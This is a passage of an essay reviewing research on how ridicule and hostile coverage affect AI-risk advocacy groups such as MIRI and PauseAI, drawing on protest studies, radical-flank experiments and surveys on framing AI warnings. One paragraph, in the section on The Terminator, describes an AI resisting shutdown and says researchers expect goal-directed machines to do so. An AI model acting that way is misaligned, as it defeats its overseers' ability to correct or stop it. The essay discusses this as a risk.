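Most people can't check the argument behind a warning about extinction, so they have to consider who is making it, and dismissive coverage attacks that source's credibility. A reader who remembers an institute's name but has a vague feeling that it was disreputable is less likely to believe its warning. The same feeling about a thriller might not stop someone from buying it, because a novel cost only about $25 in 2003 and the buyer didn't have to trust the author.

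A novelist loses little when readers dislike a book they would never have bought. A campaign can lose more, because people who come to despise it may vote against its proposals or argue against them to friends. Berger and colleagues counted sales, which can't fall below zero. Researchers studying support for a moratorium on AI would have to count new opponents as well as new supporters.

For these reasons, the book experiments apply best to the first steps people take towards an organisation. Looking up MIRI is free, unlike buying a novel, and requires no trust. The closest example of ridicule in Berger and colleagues' paper also concerns people looking for information. After the film *Borat* made fun of Kazakhstan, Hotels.com reported a 300% increase in requests for information about the country. That figure doesn't show how many people went there or what they thought of Kazakhstan. Similarly,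 an institute that received 300% more visitors after a mocking article couldn't tell from the increase alone whether they had come to join or to laugh at it.

The findings apply almost directly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A contemptuous review could sell copies, especially to people who hadn't heard of Yudkowsky or Soares. It would then have helped by leading readers to the full argument, which is a better source than the review.

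Even in these cases the gain depends on obscurity, and AI risk is no longer obscure. In 2010 the danger of extinction from AI was little known, like an unknown author's novel. By the end of 2026 it was closer to one of Grisham's, since the heads of the largest AI companies had discussed it in public. Another mocking article can make few people newly aware of the danger, though it may still introduce readers to a small group such as PauseAI. It could therefore raise the group's profile while slightly weakening belief in the danger.

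How much a loss of credibility matters also depends on what else the audience knows. Another meta-analysis found that a source's credibility makes the most difference when people have no existing attitude and can't form one from the arguments, but that its influence in those conditions fades quickly. Many readers were in that position when they first met AI risk. A group that looked foolish at first may therefore recover if people later hear its argument in a form they can follow.

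None of the experiments described here tested what people remember after reading ridicule of an advocacy group. Berger and colleagues came closest to testing awareness, using mild criticism of products, while Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing reputation, using allegations of misconduct against candidates. A direct test would have to be much larger than the usual sleeper-effect experiment, which had about 27 people in the group that received a discounting cue. Researchers would need about 250 people in each of two groups at the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. They would also need to ask separate questions about the advocacy group's name, its reputation and the danger it warns of.

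## Whether an unpopular group damages its own cause

Protest groups are a closer comparison for MIRI and PauseAI than thrillers or invented politicians. Newspapers have mocked many of them, and researchers have often asked people in the same study what they think of a group and of its cause. Most of the recent research is about climate campaigners.

### How newspapers cover protest

The protest paradigm is a common pattern of news coverage in which reporters describe what protesters look like and what they disrupt, rely on police and officials for an account of events, and give little space to what the protesters want. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) quotes a definition in which such coverage serves to "delegitimize protests and demonize protesters and maintain the status quo". Although the Harper's article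 on MIRI was not about a protest, it followed a similar pattern, including a mention of socks and sandals.

Just Stop Oil was a small British group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events from 2022 to March 2025 to press the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Newspapers mentioned it far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, usually in stories about civil unrest or crime. About a third of the Daily Mail's articles on the group used the word "eco-zealots". The Mail used "activists" or "vigilantes" for people who sawed down traffic cameras enforcing a London charge on polluting vehicles. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the Mail objected to climate protest in general more than to disruption or lawbreaking. If so, good behaviour won't protect a group from journalists who already dislike its cause.

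As Just Stop Oil became better known, it had less chance to speak for itself. In random samples of articles, the share that quoted an activist roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023, while politicians, businesses and members of the public appeared more often. Even the Guardian, which was fairly sympathetic, stated the group's demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but only 2 of 34 in June 2023. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people online in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people, or 7%, could say roughly what it was asking for.

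Some of the attention Just Stop Oil attracted did reach the issue it campaigned on. The number of articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues doubt that this was a coincidence, though the two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer. In the months when newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil most, they focused on the group itself, and coverage of licences did not rise to match. Campaigners who follow the 2023 advice to accept almost every invitation could also draw more attention to themselves than to their cause.

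### What a hostile tone does to readers

*Framing effects of television news coverage of social protest* (McLeod and Detenber, 1999) describes an experiment in which viewers watched one of three television reports on an anarchist protest. The reports differed in how strongly they supported the status quo. Stronger support made viewers more critical of the protesters, less critical of the police, and less willing to defend the protesters' right to express themselves. Viewers also identified less with the protesters and thought the protest less effective, less popular and less newsworthy. These judgements are all about the protest and the people involved, so they don't show whether the coverage changed anyone's opinion of anarchism.

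In *Protest Coverage Matters*, Brown and Mourão (2021) compared different ways of reporting a protest for Black civil rights. Readers supported the protesters more, and identified with them more, when an article presented the protest as a debate than when it focused on rioting or confrontation. But readers' prior support for the movement mattered more than the article. Coverage probably matters more for a little-known group such as PauseAI.

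In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) used real money to measure support for the cause separately from opinions of the activists. In their main experiment, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits. Each then read a short news report that described a moderate or radical protest by climate activists in a neutral or negative tone. They decided what share of their earnings to give to a climate charity, then rated the activists' behaviour.

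| What participants read | How acceptable the activists' behaviour was (0–100) | Share of earnings donated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 52.5 | 22.9% |
| Negative tone | 47.5 | 20.2% |
| Moderate protest | 57.5 | 22.1% |
| Radical protest | 42.4 | 20.9% |

The negative tone lowered the activists' rating by 5 points. It may also have lowered donations by 2.6 percentage points, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.052). The 95% interval runs from essentially no loss to a loss of 5.3 points, which would be nearly a quarter of what people gave after a neutral report. Radical tactics lowered the activists' rating by 15 points, but donations fell by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. People who disapproved of the activists were apparently still willing to give to a climate charity.

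### The activist's dilemma

An action that gets a group noticed can also make people dislike it. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, tested this in six experiments with 3,399 participants. The researchers described movements on different sides of politics, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion, and varied how extreme their protests were. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. They tended to see such actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and identified with it less.

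In five of the six experiments, these reactions also reduced support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of participants' earlier views. This is experimental evidence for the spillover that multifoliaterose described in 2010. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the same effect in a French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Researchers told participants about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared them with a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme protests.

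Other experiments have found harm only to the activists. In two studies by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruptive protest turned people against the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the climate movement or for climate action. The participants were 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) also found that people disliked obstructive protests but that their support for the activists' goals did not fall significantly.

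Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If half of Nylund's 511 British participants read about each kind of protest, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The French experiment could detect a difference of about 0.1 if it divided its participants evenly among the five conditions. The damage to the cause may be real but too small for most studies to detect, while the damage to the group is much easier to detect.

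These results apply more directly to a blockade than to a mocking profile. Participants in Feinberg and colleagues' research withdrew their support because they thought the protesters had behaved immorally, whereas a reader who laughs at someone's clothes hasn't judged him immoral. Reports of Bankman-Fried's fraud, or of sexual harassment in Rationalist group houses, are more likely to make readers withdraw support for the same reason as the participants.

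### Opinion during real campaigns

Just Stop Oil was very unpopular. In a survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned in 2023, 16% of the British public had a favourable view of it, compared with 4% of people who had voted Conservative. In the same survey, 82% of the public called climate change an important issue, as did 74% of Conservative voters. In national polls, concern about climate change stayed high from 2021 to 2025, a period that covers the group's whole campaign.

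Support for Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, fell for a while. More people supported the ban than opposed it in May 2023, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the change was among Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the Conservative government's argument that new licences would make Britain less dependent on imported energy. Few voters knew that Just Stop Oil wanted the ban, so they can't have turned against it merely because the group supported it. By February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again.

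The government still found the group useful. The Labour Party wanted to end new licences, and Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called it the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The government also cited the group to justify tougher laws on protest. In the 2023 survey, only 29% favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest, in answer to a question that did not mention Just Stop Oil. A year later, after courts had jailed members of the group for four or five years, a majority in another survey welcomed the sentences. The group's reputation seems to have made people more willing to see its members punished, even though it did not reduce their concern about the climate.

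Protests in Germany may have increased concern about climate change. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (2024) reports that Germans became more worried after protests, and it found no significant evidence of a backlash against confrontational ones. The increase was largest when the public was not yet broadly aware of the consequences of climate change.

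Experiments may look worse for protesters than studies of real campaigns do because they record people's first reaction to a group they don't know. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who hear about a real group for months may get used to it, and their initial annoyance may fade. Most people who read about an AI-risk group are meeting it for the first time, so the experiments may be the better guide to their reaction. Real campaigns also take place alongside many other events that affect opinion, so a study of them could miss a small loss of support.

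### Whether moderate allies gain

A radical group can also change how people see the moderate groups in its movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Moderates may gain support because they seem more reasonable by comparison, or lose it because people assume that everyone in the movement is alike.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities. In their first experiment, 1,116 people in the United States read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, which held peaceful demonstrations. Everyone read the same description of the second group, but the description of the first varied. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animal products. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and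 entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The table gives average support for the moderate group.

| First group's tactics and aims | Moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate aims | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical aims | 5.12 | 70.2 |
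| Radical tactics, moderate aims | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical aims | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In each experiment, when one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, with margins of error running from almost zero to about 0.25. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more, whichever party they supported. In the animal rights experiment, the group using radical tactics lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderate group gained. Participants' views on wider issues such as climate policy or eating less meat did not measurably change.

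Radical aims also made the first group less popular, but did not significantly raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders take actions more seriously than mission statements. The experiments provide little support for the idea that MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt makes a bill on AI safety reports look moderate.

Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages them to compare the two. A newspaper reader might read about them months apart and remember only that both were animal rights groups. The French experiment found no gain for a moderate climate group, although it was probably large enough to detect a gain of the size that Simpson and colleagues report. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two further experiments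 in 2024 for *The Radical Flank*, with 485 and 455 participants. Their results differed, and depended partly on how sympathetic participants already were.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real campaign comes from Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a British research group. They first described it in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. They knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would spend a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the protests, and 1,415 of the same people afterwards.

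The share of respondents who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. For each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil on the survey's scale, their support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points and their identification with it by 0.14.

But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives about 0.02, a third of the total rise of 0.06 in average support. So even if awareness of the radical group increased support for the moderate one, most of the rise probably had another cause. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, began the day before the protests and also put climate change in the news.

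Simpson and colleagues could randomly assign people to read about a radical group, but Social Change Lab could not control who noticed the protests. Someone who paid more attention to climate news that week might have become more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. A comment on Social Change Lab's earlier polling, in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, adds that the people most likely to hear about Just Stop Oil already care about the climate and may be easier to win over. Asking about both organisations in the first survey could also have encouraged people to compare them.

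Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but not because of increased awareness of Just Stop Oil. People who had become more aware of the group were slightly less supportive of those policies, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness tended to go with more support among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less support among those who did not.

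German readers divided more clearly along political lines. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. They compared the effects of recent stories about that group and about Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment on Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. These effects did not last, and over longer periods coverage of Last Generation slowed the growth of support for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters. People who comment on news sites are an unusual group, so the figures are a better guide to how committed readers reacted than to how the public did.

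According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that a radical group can help its moderate allies without being liked, if people understand its concerns and don't think it has crossed a moral line. The group is more likely to hurt those allies if it uses violence. Hendrik Meyer, who studies climate coverage at Hamburg, suggests that blocking cars may have crossed such a line in Germany.

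### AI risk in 2010 and in 2026

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with AI-risk groups. *Go Mobilize*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the first AI protests in 2023, noted that there was no significant research on whether they worked, and looked for lessons in European protests against genetically modified food. The results of the climate studies apply to AI only by analogy.

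People in Britain could dislike Just Stop Oil and still worry about the climate because they had learned about climate change from many other sources. In 2010 hardly anyone had a comparable reason to worry about extinction from AI. SIAI was the main source for many of those who had heard the argument, and a reader who dismissed SIAI might never hear it from anyone else. There was also hardly any moderate group to benefit from comparison with SIAI, since few people outside FHI's field knew of it, and CSER did not yet exist. Multifoliaterose's argument was more likely to be right in 2010 than at the other of the two dates.

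The German finding that protest had most effect before the public was broadly aware of the consequences of climate change may not apply to AI in 2010. Germans who had not thought much about those consequences had at least heard of climate change, and could find scientists and politicians who took it seriously. A reader who looked for similar support for concerns about AI in 2010 would mostly have found experts who disagreed with SIAI.

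By the end of 2026, a reader who found Yudkowsky absurd could hear a similar warning from many other people, including university scientists, former Anthropic researchers such as Coxon, and the heads of AI companies. Some of these people want much less than a worldwide halt and could look moderate beside MIRI. But many readers suspect that the company heads' warnings are advertising, so a comparison with MIRI may make the company heads sound more reasonable without making them more trusted.

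It is less clear that the public accepts AI risk as it accepts climate change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release had increased public interest in regulating AI. The paper predates the warnings of September 2026, and interest in regulation is not the same as belief in the danger. But campaigners can't assume that their cause has the broad support that protected the climate cause from Just Stop Oil's unpopularity.

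AI was also less divisive than climate policy, at least in the spring. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. While that lasts, readers are less likely to split along party lines over a radical AI group the way German commenters did over Last Generation. That could change quickly if one party took up the demand for a pause and its opponents treated the party as PauseAI's political wing.

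MIRI and PauseAI are radical mainly in what they demand. They usually rely on books, interviews and peaceful marches, which give people little reason to react as they did to vandalism in the experiments. These methods also make more moderate groups less likely to gain by comparison, since only radical tactics reliably had that effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. If another group blockaded an AI laboratory, PauseAI might look moderate, but only if people could tell the two groups apart.

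Demands and tactics are also easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a moratorium. He was proposing action by states under an international agreement, not violence by campaigners. A hostile writer can easily leave out that distinction, and readers who miss it may judge the movement as they would one that attacks people.

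## How the framing of AI-risk stories changes readers' views

Studies of climate protest give only indirect evidence of how people react to warnings about AI, but some researchers have tested AI news directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

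ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style or political slant. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means that every warning was sober and that nobody in these experiments read a story mocking the people issuing the warnings.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts readers

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, and 0.25 points in the third, with 4,800. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the later experiments they also asked about each separately.

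Reading extinction headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause these harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the result that looked most like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. People also still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

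This undercuts the claim, made by Lennard and others, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, at least for individual readers. But the experiments don't show how the claim itself affects readers, because no group read an article like Lennard's.

Attention could also shift in newsrooms, foundations and parliaments even if no reader became less worried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the question of effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

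The Effective Altruism Forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't...* looked for such effects in 2023. Extinction from AI had suddenly become news that spring, and objections soon followed. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called it a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about regulation. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". CSER's co-founder Huw Price later criticised the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*.

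The post found little sign that talk of extinction crowded out concern about AI's more immediate harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Whittaker and at least two other critics suddenly gained Twitter followers around the time AI extinction risk was in the news.

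The post also used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other subjects. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in extinction risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most subjects, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The clearest contrary evidence was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction.

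None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in AI of every kind grew in 2023, so critics could have gained followers and grants, but fewer than they otherwise would have. The post's author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, admits that each piece of evidence is weak. The author also came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little to argue about.

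That may be why the experiments have not ended the dispute. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), published months later, still contrasts "speculative ideology" about extinction with urgent present harms. Although Hoes's results refuted one dismissive frame, she used another when she announced them on social media, writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding but called her phrase "totally inappropriate".

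People who reject warnings of extinction from AI may be thinking of problems unrelated to AI rather than of its other harms. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons given by people who did not think extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% mentioned, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often.

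### Which warnings change minds

The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to comparing messengers when it tested seven real news items in April 2023. Fifty Americans saw each item. Before and after seeing it, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern | Share who trusted the outlet |
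|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 | 55% |

The largest rise in the estimate followed Yudkowsky's call in TIME for a worldwide moratorium. This is some evidence against the view that he is the wrong person to make the case, although many of the 50 readers had probably never heard of him and were reading him in a magazine they trusted. The Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, co-wrote the other TIME article, which did much worse on this measure.

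The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets persuade more people. After seeing the Economist item, 52% of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or named it for the first time, compared with about 30% for Fox News. But with groups of 50, the margin of error on that gap is nearly 20 percentage points. The items also differed in length, argument and format, so the outlet may not explain the difference. None of these readers saw the same words attributed to a scientist, a company head and a campaigner, so the results can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. That distinction has mattered more since September 2026, when company heads became some of the most outspoken people on AI risk.

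MIRI has some evidence of how its president, Soares, affects an audience. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

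People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. It still suggests that newcomers don't find MIRI's case absurd when they hear it at length and with somebody raising objections, neither of which a mocking profile offers.

The choice of words seems to matter less than the argument. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI systems. Some versions described how the systems "think and make the decisions they do", and others mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. The wording had little or no effect on people's views about losing control of AI, job losses or AI's effect on society.

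Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks and became more negative about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning their answers were that many times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the belief most closely related to extinction risk.

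Surveys need to ask separately about support for action, because someone who loses confidence in safety testing might want stricter rules or might conclude that rules are useless. In Wilson's pilot study, which left most participants more concerned, 80% also said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson had asked participants to judge how much their own views had changed, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. An earlier Observatory study, described in the LessWrong post *Paper Summary*, asked 500 Americans and Dutch people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI before and after a news item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Those who became more aware of the risk widely endorsed government regulation, but support for military involvement in AI development did not increase.

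Extinction ranked last overall among six themes when 1,063 Americans compared reasons to act in October 2025. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors tested 18 messages on these themes for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Extinction did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

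Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Their method supports a narrower conclusion, since it ranks messages against one another. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people who saw no other, and choosing a message in a survey is very different from signing a petition. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline about extinction can make people think the danger is more real and still be a weaker reason to write to a politician than a headline about their children.

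### The argument over *The Terminator*

People who explain AI risk for a living have usually tried to avoid associating it with the Terminator films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the films had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagined robots with a deep loathing for humanity and naturally found the idea ridiculous. In 2018 Yudkowsky complained to Sam Harris about journalists who insisted on putting a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody serious thought that computers would spontaneously want to do "un-nice things to humans".

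In an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes both of them, skluug argues that the comparison is better than they admit. The basic worry about AI is that people may build something more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and both parts are in the films. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet fights back because its operators panic and try to switch it off, not because it hates anybody. Researchers expect the same of a machine with almost any goal, since it can't achieve that goal once it has been switched off.

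skluug accepts that the time travel is silly and that the war is too evenly matched, which makes the real danger "worse than Terminator". Others expect AI to cause a catastrophe in ways that look nothing like the film. But skluug thinks that denying the resemblance is dishonest when the motive is to avoid sounding crazy. It may also backfire, because an audience that hears "it's not like Terminator", followed by a description of machines exterminating humanity, will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

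Piper is wrong about the plot and skluug is right. But Yudkowsky was complaining about pictures, and a still of a metal skeleton with glowing eyes doesn't show why Skynet attacked. Someone answering a question on a podcast can accept the comparison and explain which half is true. A newspaper reader who sees only the picture has to guess why Skynet attacked, and may settle on Piper's version of the plot.

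skluug also hopes that fiction can help a cause, as the philosopher Toby Ord believes *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* did for asteroid defence. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After* with doing the same for nuclear war in 1983, and explain that its viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Ord's asteroid films followed news of a real comet hitting Jupiter. *The Terminator* had no such event behind it when it came out in 1984, and for decades it seems to have persuaded few people of anything. In December 2022, only about 7% of the Observatory's participants mentioned AI, robots or anything similar when asked for three possible causes of human extinction in the next century. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the coverage that followed, the figure was 12%, and Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later put it at 24%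 for Americans.

Interviews suggest how people can know *The Terminator* so well without expecting it to come true. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked 60 students in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI, and separately asked what they thought would happen. Many thought of *The Terminator* first. About a third used a film title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand; one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The students rarely treated the films as predictions, but some thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. For people like these, a Terminator picture may make a story easier to understand without making it more frightening or more ridiculous.

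The closest experiments concern autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Critics accused the campaigners of scaremongering, while others feared the phrase would make a serious issue sound like a comic book. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested both ideas in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half read about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". Opposition to the weapons was nearly the same in both groups, and a majority of each supported a campaign to ban them. The "killer robots" label did seem to get the campaign more press coverage.

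Carpenter and Kevin Young then asked another 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films they had seen, either before or after asking for their views on autonomous weapons. They reported in Good Authority that asking about the films first made no significant difference to people's views overall, but made the keenest science-fiction viewers more hostile to the weapons.

With about 500 people in each half, these surveys could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Autonomous weapons are also easier to believe in than extinction, so people had less reason to find the subject silly. "Killer robots" describes machines, so these surveys are a poor guide to the effect of labels for people, such as "doomer".

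A whole film may affect people more than a reference to one. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The stories were not about AI, but campaigners whose opponents already accuse them of encouraging violence still have a reason to be careful with skluug's advice.

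### Telling readers who is behind a warning

Some critics think the press has been too kind to people who warn about AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* points to TIME's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and argues that reporters repeated such predictions because frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Freethink also cites an analysis of British headlines in early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. This shows that the coverage was gloomy, but the other headlines were not necessarily about extinction.

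Freethink argues that journalists should ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. It complains that stories rarely mention the Rationalists and effective altruists, or their main funders, who include Tallinn, the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and, before his conviction, Bankman-Fried. It adds that stories usually omit the cryptocurrency donation, worth more than half a billion dollars, that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The article asks reporters to place each warning "within the networks that produce" it, not to denounce every one.

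That request is reasonable and easy to separate from mockery. Readers can weigh the fact that Tallinn funds an institute, whereas calling the institute a doomsday cult tells them what to conclude. Freethink's own article mixes the two, since it also says that the validity of the movement's claims "hardly matters" to those who make them.

Freethink offers no evidence that readers would react differently if they knew about the funding. The Observatory found that news items tended to raise awareness more when people trusted the outlet, which suggests that damaging information about a source could weaken its message. But trust in CNN is different from trust in a charity's donors, and the effect probably depends on what is disclosed. Readers who learn that a company head sells AI have an obvious motive to suspect, but learning that a rich man gives money to prevent extinction could either make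 them suspicious or convince them that he means it.

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of ridicule. Researchers could isolate it by giving people one of three versions of the same article about AI risk. The first would say nothing about funding, the second would name the funders in a neutral sentence, and the third would give the same facts in a mocking tone. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of disclosure, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of ridicule. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Adding a version with a Terminator picture would also test the effect of such pictures, which is the other point in dispute.

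Even neutral disclosure would mislead readers if journalists applied it to only one side. Freethink contrasts "AI doomsayers" with "AI optimists" who "build", but its three questions apply equally to an investor or executive who says the danger is imaginary. If readers learn who pays those warning of the danger but not who pays those dismissing it, they may trust the dismissals more for no good reason.

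## What happened after hostile or mocking coverage of AI-risk groups

Nobody controlled who read Slate's article about the basilisk or critics' reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an experimenter could, so whatever followed may have had other causes. The advantage of real cases is that they involve outcomes organisations want, such as readers, donations and laws.

### How people found LessWrong

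Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers every autumn from 2011 to 2014 and asked how they had found the site. The main answers were Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, a link from another blog, a friend, and Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. Press articles, friendly or hostile, were not among the main answers.

This fits Muehlhauser's view that the essays and the novel were MIRI's best recruiting tools. But people tend to name the last thing that brought them in, so someone who saw a joke about LessWrong in 2012 and read the novel a year later would probably have named the novel.

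The surveys give a rough measure of how the readership changed after Slate published Auerbach's article in July 2014. The number of respondents fell 8%, from 1,636 in 2013 to 1,503 in the autumn of 2014, but Alexander had kept the second survey open for 27 days instead of 40 and saw no good evidence that the readership had shrunk. The total would probably have changed more if the article had attracted or driven away many readers, though a small gain could have hidden a small loss. Several of the site's best-known writers, including Alexander, were also moving to their own blogs at the time, which would have reduced the total regardless of the article.

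### Effective altruism after FTX

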